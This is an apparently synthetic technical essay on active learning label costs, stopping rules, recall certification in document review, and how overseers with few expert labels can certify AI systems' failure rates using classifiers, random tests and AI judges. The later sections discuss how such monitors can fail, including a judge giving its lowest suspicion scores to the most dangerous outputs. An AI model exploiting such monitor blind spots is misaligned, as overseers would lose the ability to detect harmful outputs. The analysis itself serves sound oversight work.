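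But a prover can't demonstrate in this way that there is no interval. A lying prover can send the same messages an honest one would send if the target were empty, so the verifier still needs about 900 labels at ε = 0.001, as it would without a prover. *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* (Caro, Eisert and colleagues, 2024) proves similar limits for a wide range of problems, including many where the learner has to tell one particular case from many alternatives and exchanging ordinary (non-quantum) messages with an untrusted prover doesn't reduce the number of queries.

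### Where one prover does save labels

A prover is more useful in the agnostic case. The verifier can easily measure that a classifier is wrong on 15% of the data, but it can't easily tell whether another classifier in the class does much better.

For thresholds, the prover can show that no classifier has an error below a certain level. Suppose 10% of the data lies below 0.4 and is labeled +1, while another 10% lies above 0.6 and is labeled −1. A threshold that gets any of the first group right must label everything above 0.4 as +1, so it gets the whole second group wrong. Every threshold therefore has an error of at least 10%, and the verifier only has to check the sizes of the two groups.

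Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to a class made of d thresholds side by side. For a fixed ε, the verifier needs about √d labels, ignoring logarithms, while learning needs about d, but the verifier has to accept an error of up to twice the lowest error in the class, plus ε. In *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) have since shown that order √k/ε² labelled examples are enough to verify unions of k intervals without the factor of two. This matches a general lower bound of order √d/ε² by Mutreja and Shafer. But for another class, constructed by Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier needs as many examples as a learner, up to a logarithmic factor.

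The verifier can use fewer than √d expert labels by having the prover do most of the labelling, provided that unlabelled examples are freely available and each example has one correct label that the prover can look up. In the version in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024), the verifier mixes (8/ε) ln(2/δ) examples that the expert has already labelled into a much larger unlabelled set, and sends them all to the prover to label, in random order. It rejects the prover if any of the returned labels differs from the expert's.

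With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the expert labels about 2,950 examples, and for a class of VC dimension 10 the prover labels on the order of 100,000. The prover can't tell which examples are checks, so if it mislabels more than 0.125% of all the examples it labels, the verifier catches it at least 97.5% of the time. A smaller share of wrong labels does little harm to the learning. The number of labels the expert provides doesn't depend on the VC dimension, but it is still proportional to 1/ε.

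### Two provers who compete

With a single prover, nobody contradicts a false claim that there is nothing to find. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) add a second prover and assume that at least one of the two is honest, though the learner doesn't know which. The learner must choose the better of two models.

The learner sends a set of examples to two provers, and each reports labels for them. If the reports match, the labels are correct, because one prover is honest. If they differ, the learner has the expert label one disputed example. This shows which prover lied, and the learner accepts the other prover's labels. The expert labels at most one example.

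Without provers, a learner choosing between two models needs on the order of 10,000 labels to pick one whose error is within 0.01 of the better model's. With one prover, it needs on the order of 100 labels using the method of Goldwasser and colleagues, and with two provers it needs one label.

When both models are very accurate, examples on which they differ are hard to find. Canetti and colleagues solve this with a protocol for adding up a quantity over all possible examples. One prover states the total and the subtotals for two halves of the examples. If the total is false, at least one subtotal must be false too, and the other prover points to it. They repeat this within that half until a single example remains, which the learner checks. The provers then swap roles. There are about 10³⁰ possible 100-bit examples, but each stage takes only 100 rounds.

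The learner uses these totals to check that the provers are giving it a fair random sample of the disputed examples. It can then choose a model whose error is at most, say, 1.1 times the better model's, however small both errors are. The expert still labels only one example. With a single prover, the learner would have to check almost every possible example to get comparable precision.

The protocol for totals could also certify a single classifier. If each example's value is its probability when the classifier gets it wrong, and zero otherwise, these values add up to the classifier's error rate. The learner would obtain this rate exactly with two expert labels, one for each stage.

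To get these savings, the learner must be able to choose which example the expert labels. If the expert labels only random examples, a guarantee to within η takes at least 1/η labels. For the high-precision version, the learner must also know the probability of each example. The provers may have to examine every possible example. Canetti and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about hard computational problems, no general method avoids exponential time, but they give an efficient version for models that depend on only a few known input bits.

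### What the learner has to trust

The table shows what it takes to certify the empty interval with ε = 0.001.

| Help | What the learner must trust | Work for the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Known prior | the prior, especially for narrow intervals | 14 labels with the prior above, for an average guarantee |
| Search | the expert's claim that there is no counterexample | one exhaustive search |
| One prover | nothing the prover claims | about 900 labels |
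| Two competing provers | that one of them is honest and knows the target | at most one label |

In the last row, each prover must either name a point inside the interval or say there is none. If both say there is none, the learner accepts this. If one names a point, the expert labels it. The learner therefore gets the same kind of answer as from Search, but the expert doesn't have to search.

The learner can't check any of these assumptions with the few labels it has. Past targets could support a prior, but only if someone learned them precisely enough to notice narrow intervals. Canetti and colleagues suggest that assuming an honest prover is less demanding than it looks, because competing provers can earn rewards for exposing each other. But rewards don't help if neither prover knows about the interval. Two provers who learned from the same incomplete data could both report in good faith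 that no interval exists, and the learner would then issue a false certificate.

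## How do people who use active learning decide when to stop?

Most users of active learning have no prior, no competing provers and no expert who can search for counterexamples. For *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), Romberg, Schröder and colleagues surveyed people who work on language processing and collected details of 33 recent projects with human annotators. Labelling stopped when the budget ran out in 39% of these projects, and after a fixed number of rounds or examples in another 12%. Only 30% stopped after testing the model on held-out labels, and 12% used an algorithmic stopping rule. Ecology papers rarely state a stopping rule, according to *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026).

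### Rules that need no extra labels

Most algorithmic stopping rules use only the learner's existing labels, unlabelled pool and current classifier. One common rule is to stop when the classifier's predictions stop changing. In Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker's 2009 version, the last few classifiers label the same set of unlabelled examples, and learning stops when their average agreement, corrected for chance, reaches 0.99.

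Stable predictions show that new labels have stopped changing the classifier, but the classifier may still be wrong. Suppose the target has one interval from 0.2 to 0.5 and another from 0.70 to 0.72. A learner that has located the ends of the first interval will keep making the same predictions, with an error of about 0.02, until it happens to query a point in the second interval.

Other rules use the model's confidence. One averages the model's estimated probability of error on each example in the pool, and stops when the average falls to 0.01. This average is a reliable estimate of the error only if the model's probabilities are reliable. The neural network that Cohn and colleagues trained was confidently wrong about a whole region it had never sampled, and this rule would have estimated almost no error there.

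Ishibashi and Hino (2021), in *Stopping Criterion for Active Learning Based on Error Stability*, do prove a bound, but it is on the change in the error. Their rule is for Bayesian models, which keep a probability distribution over classifiers and update it with each label. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, from the new distribution to the old one. If errors lie between 0 and 1, the latest label can have raised the average error by at most

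r(D) = exp(W((D − 1)/e) + 1) − 1,

where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of x·eˣ. Measuring D in the opposite direction gives the bound on how far the error can have fallen. For small D, r(D) is about √(2D), so if D is 0.00005, the change is at most about 0.01. The learner stops when the sum of the two bounds has shrunk to a chosen fraction of what it was after the first label.

This bound holds even though the learner chose its own examples, whereas the usual bounds of this type on the error itself assume examples drawn independently at random. But it covers only one label at a time. If each of the next hundred labels would reduce the error by 0.001, the rule may stop even though together they would reduce it by 0.1.

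*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes a newer rule for language models. It measures how smoothly the model represents the examples it selects, and stops when this suggests that the informative ones have run out. That is also a sign that learning has slowed, but the error may still be high.

A held-out random test set can bound a classifier's error. If the classifier makes no mistakes on 299 random labeled examples, its error is at most 1% with 95% confidence. Many users collect such labels but don't use them to compute a bound. According to *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of active learning with language models, a widely used rule is to stop when the improvement on a validation set falls below a threshold. To get a guarantee from the same labels, the user would have to bound the error itself and correct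 for checking it after every round.

### Choosing a rule by its cost

Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues (2021) carried out the first large comparison of stopping rules, *Hitting the Target*. They tried 13 rules on nine fully labelled datasets with three kinds of model: support vector machines, random forests and small neural networks. The learner started with at least ten labels and added ten per round, and they repeated each experiment 30 times. They compared the rules by total cost:

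cost = (1 − a) × m × n + j × l.

Here a is the model's accuracy when the rule stops, m is the cost of a mistake, n is the number of predictions the model will make over its lifetime, j is the number of labels used, and l is the cost of a label.

The best stopping rule depends heavily on the costs of mistakes and labels. For a mammogram classifier with an assumed 336,000 predictions, $10,742 per mistake and $13.60 per label, one percentage point of accuracy is worth about $36 million, or 2.7 million labels, so it pays to stop late. For an advertiser who makes 2,000 predictions, with $20 per mistake and $1 per label, a percentage point is worth only 400 labels, and rules that stop sooner do better.

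Only six of the 13 rules stopped in every run. Some stopped while accuracy was still rising quickly, and others stopped erratically or not at all. With support vector machines, the two rules based on stable predictions stopped close to where accuracy levelled off and were good choices over a wide range of costs. But with neural networks, Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker's rule did not stop on one dataset.

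These models are small by current standards, and the recommendations are based on averages over datasets. The recommendations can help a user pick a stopping rule, but the user still won't know how accurate their own model is when labeling stops.

### Showing that few documents are missing

In document review, people often have to show that their recall, the share of relevant documents they have found, is high enough before they stop. In a lawsuit, one side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a huge collection, and in a medical systematic review, researchers try to find every study on a question. A learner ranks the documents, experts read the ones most likely to be relevant, and their decisions retrain the learner.

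The labels of the documents that the learner selected can't show how many of the unselected documents are relevant. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. The team would have seen the same labels even if every unselected document were relevant, so a valid bound has to allow for that possibility.

The team therefore has to sample documents that the learner didn't select. Suppose it has read 10,000 of 100,000 documents and found all 1,000 relevant ones. To show with 95% confidence that its recall is at least 95%, it must rule out 53 or more relevant documents among the 90,000 it hasn't read. To do that, it must label about 4,950 of them, chosen at random, and find none relevant. If the collection contained only 100 relevant documents, the team would have to rule out six or more, which would take about 35,400 labels.

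Choosing documents more cleverly doesn't help much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that ruling out the possibility that m of the N unselected documents are relevant takes on the order of N/m labels, even if the team adapts its choices and has read everything the learner selected. This is the same difficulty as certifying the empty interval, with m/N in place of ε.

People can also easily mistake a small number of missed documents for high recall. If 1% of a collection is relevant and an audit shows that missed documents make up at most 0.5% of the collection, recall could be as low as 50%.

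### Fixing the stopping point in advance

Reviewers can also label a random sample of the whole collection first, then track how many of the sample's relevant documents the review has found. This works with any software and any reading order, but it takes many labels when relevant documents are rare. If 1% are relevant, a sample with 100 relevant documents takes about 10,000 labels. If the review has found 80 of those 100, its estimated recall is 80%, which is still uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way.

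Many teams check the estimated recall after every batch and stop the first time it reaches their target. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) show in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that this biases the estimate upward, because a team is more likely to stop when the estimate happens to be too high. For example, if the target is 50% and the sample contains ten relevant documents, the team stops when it finds the fifth, but its true recall at that point averages only about 45%.

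Lewis and colleagues instead calculate in advance how many of the sampled relevant documents the team must find. For 80% recall with 95% confidence, the smallest sample that works has 14, and the team has to find all of them. If its recall were below 80%, it would have found all 14 with a probability of at most 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. With 13, this would be 5.5%, which is too high. Larger samples allow the team to stop with some still missing:

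| Relevant documents in the sample | Number to find before stopping | Average recall at that point | Random labels if 1% are relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 93% | 1,400 |
| 30 | 28 | 90% | 3,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 88% | 5,000 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 15,800 |
| 457 | 380 | 83% | 45,700 |

Using the smallest sample often increases the total amount of reading. The last few relevant documents tend to be far down the ranking, so a team that waits to find all 14 relevant documents in its sample may read almost everything. Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews of about 160,000 news articles on nine topics. On a topic for which about 3% of the articles were relevant, the worst of 100 runs with the smallest sample required about 152,000 readings. The worst case was lowest with 129 relevant documents in the sample. On another topic, the worst case required 14 times more reading with 14 relevant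 documents than with 30.

The smallest sample was best for articles about Algeria, which made up only 0.24% of the collection. Each relevant document in the sample required labelling about 410 irrelevant ones. The learner found every relevant article within 6,400 documents, so stopping earlier would have gained little.

### Testing what is left

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, propose sampling the unread documents once the learner seems to have found most of the relevant ones. Reviewers stop when they can use the sample to reject, at their chosen confidence level, the hypothesis that recall is still below the target.

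In one of their test collections, proving that the target had been reached would have taken far more reading than reaching it. The collection contained 5,999 computer science papers, of which 47 were relevant. After reading 970 papers, the simulated reviewer had found 45 of the relevant ones, so recall was above 95%. To prove this, the reviewer had to rule out that three or more of the remaining 5,029 papers were relevant. By my calculation, doing so with a random sample would take about 3,180 papers, none of them relevant.

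Across 21 collections, Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test saved 15% of the reading on average and missed its 95% recall target in 3.3% of runs. A variant that treats the most recently read documents as a random sample saved 17% and missed the target in about 1% of runs. Treating them this way is usually cautious because the learner puts the documents most likely to be relevant first. Stopping after 50 irrelevant documents in a row saved 41% but missed the target in 39% of runs. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen acknowledge that they don't formally correct for repeating the test.

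### How the rules compare in 2026

In *Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026) compared 15 stopping methods in 223 simulated reviews of 81 real collections. Only Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test met its recall target every time, but it stopped late. With a target of 95%, screening continued through an average of 34% of the remaining documents after recall had reached the target. With a target of 80%, the test stopped at an average recall of 98%. Rules that stop after a fixed run of irrelevant documents reached an average recall of only 34% across the settings tested.

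Müller-Hansen co-wrote this comparison, though the simulations are public and the gap between the methods is large. Repke and colleagues also excluded some of the hardest cases, those with very few relevant documents.

In *When to stop reviewing*, Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026) ran 35,000 simulations on five collections with ASReview, a popular screening program. To find every relevant study, a reviewer had to read 3% of one collection on average but 77% of another, so no fixed percentage works for both. Another method is to estimate the number of relevant studies from an initial sample and stop once the review has found that many. This worked reliably in only 2% of simulations.

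Published reviews often don't state their stopping rule, so readers can't judge the risk. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, this was true of 57 of 96 reviews that excluded documents automatically. *The AI risk repository*, which does state its rule, drew on a search that returned about 26,000 records. The team aimed for 95% recall and planned to read until it met four conditions, including reading more than 10% of the records and finding nothing relevant in the last 50. Even if those 50 were a random sample of the unread records, up to about 6% of the unread records, or around 1,400, could still be relevant.

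### Stopping when the decision is clear

Readers don't always need high recall. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, point out that a patent examiner needs only one document describing an earlier invention to reject an application. They propose stopping when the next document is no longer worth the effort of reading it.

Suppose an examiner who has found nothing so far estimates a 2% chance that a relevant document exists and, if it does, a 1% chance that it comes next. If finding it would prevent a £100,000 mistake, reading the next document is worth 0.02 × 0.01 × £100,000, or £20. At £5 per document, the examiner should read it. Fletcher and Stevenson's formula gives 40p because it multiplies by the 2% twice, so an examiner who followed it would stop too early here. In their experiments on patent searches and medical reviews, their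 rules still generally did better than recall-based ones after reading costs were subtracted, under the costs and payoffs they assumed.

*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes stopping a medical review once its question has a sufficiently certain answer, and reports comparable results from far fewer documents. This suits researchers who want to know how well a diagnostic test works, but not a litigant who has to hand over 80% of the relevant documents, because the litigant's obligation is to reach a given recall.

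## What can an overseer with few expert labels rely on?

An overseer who screens an AI system's outputs has a problem much like the litigant's. The system produces far more outputs than experts can read, and the bad ones that matter most are those nobody has read. Many overseers therefore train a classifier on the experts' judgements and use it to flag bad outputs before they reach users. Similarly, a reward model scores outputs during training, and the AI system learns to produce outputs that score well.

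The claim that a system never produces a particular kind of bad output corresponds to the empty interval. Suppose a system that answers medical questions never gives a wrong dose for a child. A classifier that flags no doses is then correct, and a learner can return it without any labels. But to show that at most 1 answer in 1,000 contains a wrong dose, experts have to check about 3,000 random answers and find no errors. If 1 answer in 10,000 does contain a wrong dose, a sample of 3,000 has no errors about 74% of the time, so the experts usually see the same labels as they would if the system never made the error. Choosing which answers to check helps only if the overseer has some idea where the errors are.

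### A budget of 3,000 labels

Suppose the overseer can get 3,000 expert labels and has to divide them between training the classifier and testing it on random outputs. The table uses the formula for a random test at 95% confidence.

| Labels for testing | Mistakes allowed | Labels left for learning | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,000 | none |
| 299 | 0 | 2,701 | 1% |
| 628 | 2 | 2,372 | 1% |
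| 2,995 | 0 | 5 | 0.1% |

Certifying an error rate below 1% leaves most of the label budget for learning, but certifying one below 0.1% uses almost all of it. The 628-label test is usually better than the 299-label test, because a classifier with a true error of 0.1% passes the longer test about 97% of the time and the shorter one only 74% of the time. If the true error is 0.5%, a test that the classifier passes 95% of the time takes about 3,100 labels, more than the whole budget.

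If the overseer uses all 3,000 labels for learning, the classifier may be excellent, but how much the overseer knows about its accuracy depends on how the learner used the labels. The simple interval learner would label 1,500 random outputs and use the remaining labels to find the edges of any bad region. The random sample has a 95% chance of hitting any single bad region that covers 0.2% of the outputs, and a higher chance for larger regions. If none of the sampled outputs are bad, the overseer can also be 95% confident that bad outputs make up at most 0.2% of the total, because the sample is a fair test of the default answer "flag nothing". A neural network trained on 3,000 selected examples has no such bound, because its accuracy on those examples isn't a reliable estimate of its accuracy on the rest.

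Overall error is also a poor measure when bad outputs are rare. If 1 output in 1,000 is bad, a classifier that flags nothing has an error of 0.1% and passes the 628-label test 97% of the time. The overseer should instead test a random sample of the outputs that the classifier lets through. If no more than two of 628 sampled outputs were bad, that would show that at most 1% of the released outputs are bad. In a system that releases a million outputs a day, up to 10,000 a day could still be bad.

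### Fewer expert labels for ad-safety models

The best-known recent saving in expert labels comes from Google's ad-safety work. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a way to train language models to recognise ads that break a policy, such as clickbait:

1. A language model with no special training labels a large set of ads as clickbait or harmless.
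2. A program clusters the ads in each group separately and looks for places where a clickbait cluster overlaps a harmless one.
3. Within each overlap, it picks pairs of similar ads with different labels and sends them to experts.
4. The program splits the expert labels at random into a training set and an evaluation set, and the model learns from the training set. The whole process then repeats with the improved model, until it agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other or stops improving.

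The comparison models learned from about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. On the easier of two tasks, the new method used about 400 expert-labelled examples for training and 250 for evaluation. On the harder one, it used about 250 for training and 150 for evaluation. Evaluation took about 38% of the expert-labelled examples in each task. The training sets were about 250 times smaller than the crowdsourced ones on the easier task and 400 times smaller on the harder one. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models that Google uses in production.

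Krause and Chang measured agreement with experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For a model with 3.25 billion parameters, the new method raised kappa from 0.36 to 0.56 on the easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on the harder one. A model with 1.8 billion parameters did about as well with either kind of data. The new method used far fewer labels in every case, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that reduction comes from choosing the examples. The crowd workers agreed with the experts only moderately (0.59 and 0.41), so better labels may explain part of the gain. A comparison with a few hundred randomly chosen ads, labelled by the same experts, would separate the effect of choosing examples from the effect of better labels.

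The evaluation labels can't certify the classifier either. They came from the same borderline pairs as the training labels, and about 40% of the selected ads were positive, compared with under 1% of real traffic. They measure how well the model handles difficult ads that the process has already found. If the first model confidently labels some new kind of clickbait as harmless, and no similar ad has the opposite label, the process may never send an example to an expert. Random sampling wouldn't exclude such ads, but 250 random ads would contain fewer than three clickbait ads on average.

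### Mixed results for preference labels

Developers usually train reward models on comparisons, in which a judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Choosing which pairs to compare is an active learning problem, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a problem-dependent bound on the number of labels. Its algorithms also beat earlier ones in experiments.

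Two other experiments from 2026 gave different results on how much selection helps. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected candidate answers from 30 language models and used a reward model to predict each answer's quality and how uncertain that prediction was. The best methods picked pairs that probably contained one good answer and one bad one. The resulting data performed as well as or better than data chosen by fixed rules, with as little as a sixth of the labels.

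Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that selecting pairs had almost no advantage over using random ones. They tested one selection method on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. Selection did help in one fragile case, training the small model Gemma-2B to be harmless. Some runs with random pairs badly damaged the model's general abilities, while runs with selected pairs did not.

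The results may differ because the answers came from different sources. Oh and colleagues drew all the candidates from the model they were training, so the pairs probably differed less in how much the model could learn from them. The other experiment used answers from thirty models of different sizes, which gave its selection method more variety to choose from. AI models supplied the preference labels in both experiments, so neither measures how many expert labels an overseer would save.

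### How far an AI judge can stretch expert labels

An overseer can also have an AI judge label everything and use the experts to correct it. In prediction-powered inference, the judge scores N outputs, and experts and the judge both score another n, with n much smaller than N. The estimate of the failure rate is

(the judge's average score on the N outputs) + (the average of expert score minus judge score on the n outputs).

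Suppose the judge flags 4,000 of 100,000 outputs, or 4.0%. Among 500 other outputs, it flags 18 and the experts mark 25 as bad, a difference of 1.4 percentage points. Adding this difference to the 4.0% gives an estimated failure rate of 5.4%. The addition removes any consistent bias in the judge, but a judge that makes many errors still makes the estimate less precise.

A refinement weights the judge's scores according to how useful they are. With the best weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the expert labels alone. In simulations with judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that the refined intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the standard ones. However, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found only a marginal gain from this refinement on a set of human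 preferences that correlated weakly with the AI's.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge makes each expert label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. This limit applies to any unbiased method when the scores are yes-or-no and the labels are chosen at random. It is 1.25 at ρ² = 0.2 and 1.67 at ρ² = 0.4. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and describes one below 0.2 as too poor to use.

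Dorner and colleagues also proved that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge is wrong at least as often as the system it evaluates, provided the judge is right at least half the time. Such a judge can at most double the value of the expert labels, so 3,000 labels with the judge are worth no more than 6,000 without it. Suppose a system fails on 5% of requests and the judge is also wrong on 5%. At best, the judge catches every failure and wrongly flags another 5% of outputs, so half its flags are false. ρ² is then about 0.47, and each expert label is worth about 1.9 labels without the judge.

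The limit is higher for a better judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit is four. A judge can be better than the system when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when developers have plenty of data to train a specialised judge. In tests on general-knowledge questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found gains below two for yes-or-no judgements, except when strong models judged a much weaker one.

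Rare failures are harder for the overseer, because the judge has to be extremely accurate to make fewer mistakes than the system. If the system fails once in 1,000 outputs, a judge that catches every failure but wrongly flags 1% of the good outputs makes about ten times as many mistakes as the system. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the expert labels, ρ², is then about 0.09, so combining the verdicts with 3,000 random expert labels estimates the failure rate about as precisely as 3,300 expert labels alone.

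The same judge would still be very useful for finding the failures. It would flag about 1,100 of 100,000 outputs, and experts who read them would find all 100 bad ones. But the overseer doesn't know that the judge catches every bad output. To check this, experts have to read a random sample of the outputs it didn't flag.

### What the correction assumes

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) states that the method assumes both sets of outputs are random samples from the same population and that the judge stays fixed. Outputs that an active learner chose for training don't meet the first condition. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recent extensions allow adaptive choices, but these extensions need their own formulas. The usual confidence intervals also become unreliable with few expert labels, and Arawjo's software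 reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15.

Leaving out the correction is worse. Arawjo found that treating an AI judge's scores as human scores can produce false findings, and that for many measures of agreement the risk is highest when the judge and the humans agree almost perfectly. Dorner and colleagues show that a fairly accurate judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the judge is right on 80% of them. Model A is right on those questions and on half of the rest, while model B is right on all of them. Scored against the judge's labels, A gets 90% and B gets only 80%, because B disagrees with the judge wherever the judge is wrong. A correction estimated on one model may also fail on another, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), so the overseer may need new expert labels for each new version of the system.

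More judges add little if they make the same mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, asked 32 language models how pairs of sentences relate. When they counted only whether each answer was right or wrong, the panel was worth about two independent votes.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test of whether a system's failure rate is below a limit. It treats the system as unsafe until the evidence shows otherwise. The test uses the experts' labels to estimate how often the judge flags bad outputs and how often it flags good ones, then converts the failure limit into a flag limit. If the judge flags 90% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones, a failure limit of 25% becomes a flag limit of 30%. The system passes only if the judge flags fewer than 30% of its outputs, by a margin that allows for the uncertainty in all these estimates.

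Whether the judge helps depends on the failure rate. Under Feng and colleagues' condition, the judge in this example makes the test more powerful than one that uses only expert labels if the true failure rate is 20%. But if the limit is 1% and the true rate is 0.5%, a judge that catches 90% of failures helps only if it wrongly flags fewer than about 0.2% of good outputs. The test also relies on an approximation that may be inaccurate when failures are rare.

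### Finding one bad output

Sometimes the overseer needs only one confirmed failure, for example to show that a system isn't ready for release. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies this kind of search, although it applies it to finding a correct solution to a mathematics or programming problem. A language model generates candidates, and a reward model scores them with little effort. A verifier that takes much more effort to run then checks selected candidates until it finds a correct one.

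If we knew the chance of passing at each score, the best policy would be to verify only candidates whose chance exceeded a break-even value. Suppose generating and scoring a candidate takes 1 unit of effort and verifying one takes 10. A tenth of the candidates score high and pass half the time, while the others pass 1% of the time. The break-even value is 25%, so we verify only the high-scoring candidates. Each takes an average of 10 units to find and another 10 to verify, and half of them pass, so we expect to use 40 units per passing candidate.

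In practice we don't know these chances. Dughmi and colleagues' algorithm, ADAP, works in rounds with growing budgets, each time generating more candidates and verifying the highest-scoring ones it hasn't checked yet. If higher-scoring candidates are at least as likely to pass as lower-scoring ones, its expected cost is at most 154 times that of the best policy with full knowledge. In experiments, its cost was about three times that of budgets chosen with hindsight for each problem in mathematics, and about four times in programming.

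Finding one positive example can take far fewer labels than learning which examples are positive. We adapt an example from Dughmi and colleagues. Half of a system's outputs are of one common type, and the rest are spread evenly over 1,000 rare types. The overseer knows that if anything is bad, the common type is, but each rare type may be good or bad independently of the others. One label on the common type therefore finds a bad output if there is one. To predict the labels of all outputs with an error of 5%, the overseer needs about 800 labels, because a guess about any unlabelled rare type has a 50% chance of being wrong.

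ADAP's guarantee holds only if a positive exists. Otherwise, the search never ends. Dughmi and colleagues excluded problems for which the language model had produced no correct solution, which left 27 of the 60 mathematics problems. An overseer searching for bad outputs can't make that exclusion, because they are trying to find out whether any exist.

The guarantee also requires informative scores. An AI judge might give its lowest suspicion scores to the most dangerous outputs, perhaps because they look like ordinary technical help. Without some assumption about how scores relate to failures, the cost depends on a version of the star number that counts how many places a single positive could be. For intervals, this number is infinite, and if an expert check costs 1,000 times as much as generating an output, every search policy costs at least 250 times the optimum in the worst case.

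A search that finds no bad outputs can still be evidence that few exist, depending on how the overseer chose which outputs to label. Dughmi and colleagues prove that if an active learner guarantees an error of at most ε for every target, its queries will probably include a bad output whenever the fraction of bad outputs exceeds 2ε. So if such a learner sees no bad output, the overseer can conclude that the fraction is at most 2ε. But for a class like intervals, a learner with that guarantee needs on the order of 1/ε labels, so certifying the outputs this way doesn't save labels.

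### Which parts of the theory carry over

The theorems about large savings assume that the concept class contains the target. A neural network can represent very complicated rules, but training may not find the one that experts follow. In Krause and Chang's experiments, every model's agreement with the experts leveled off below the experts' agreement with each other. If no available classifier is perfect, the noise-free theorems do not apply, and the general guarantee for noisy labels is a constant-factor saving.

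Experts also disagree. The kappa between experts was 0.81 on Krause and Chang's easier task and 0.78 on the harder one. With 40% positive examples, two experts therefore gave different labels to roughly one ad in ten. The ads were borderline, and experts presumably agree more often about ordinary ones. Still, CAL would soon delete the best classifier if it treated every such label as correct. An error bound of 0.1% also has no clear meaning for outputs that experts can't agree on, so the overseer first needs a rule for settling disagreements.

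Asymptotic guarantees also assume that the data distribution and target stay fixed while the number of labels grows. But ad policies change, users find new ways to misuse a system, and developers replace the system itself. A test on a random sample also depends on the distribution staying fixed. If a classifier has a certified error of 1% and a new kind of output, on which it is always wrong, grows to 2% of the traffic, the error can rise to almost 3%. Krause and Chang prefer small training sets partly because of such changes, since retraining on a few hundred examples is quick. I think they are right about training, but each new classifier also needs a new test.

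Finally, 3,000 labels may be too few for the savings to begin. For most real problems, nobody knows the constants, so the overseer has to measure the savings instead of inferring them from the theorem.

The lower bounds carry over to neural networks better than the label savings do. The argument about the empty interval requires only that a bad region could be in many different places, and a neural network allows at least as many as a set of intervals does. Noise and changing data make certification harder. Testing a random sample of current outputs also carries over, as long as the experts' final labels are the standard the overseer cares about.

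### Choosing a method and deciding to deploy

Someone who trusts the asymptotic theory could argue that the overseer should use active learning by default, because it eventually needs fewer labels than passive learning. A cautious version that gives some of its labels to a passive learner would need at most a constant factor more labels than passive learning alone. The overseer has to train a classifier somehow, and it would waste expert time to reject a probably better method just because nobody can certify its advantage.

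A sceptic could reply that the overseer has 3,000 labels and should count only savings shown at that scale. The results of Oh and colleagues support this view, since their selection method took much more computing time for almost no gain. An unverified saving also can't justify a smaller testing budget.

The first argument is stronger when the overseer is choosing a training method. The overseer can train one classifier on selected examples and another on random ones, then compare them on outputs where they disagree. As we saw, this takes few labels when the choice matters, and the overseer doesn't need to know either classifier's error.

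If a company would deploy a system only because a classifier filters out its bad outputs, it needs a bound on how many get through. The overseer should then set aside a random test set before training begins and have experts label it only once the classifier is final. If the system is already acceptable without the filter, the company mainly needs to know that the filter does more good than harm.

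With 3,000 labels, a random test can't bring the upper bound on the failure rate much below 0.1%. Lowering it further requires other evidence, such as a reliable prior or an expert's search for failures. Without such evidence, the company can still limit how many outputs the system produces. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 10,000 outputs a day would include about 10 bad ones, while 10 million would include about 10,000.
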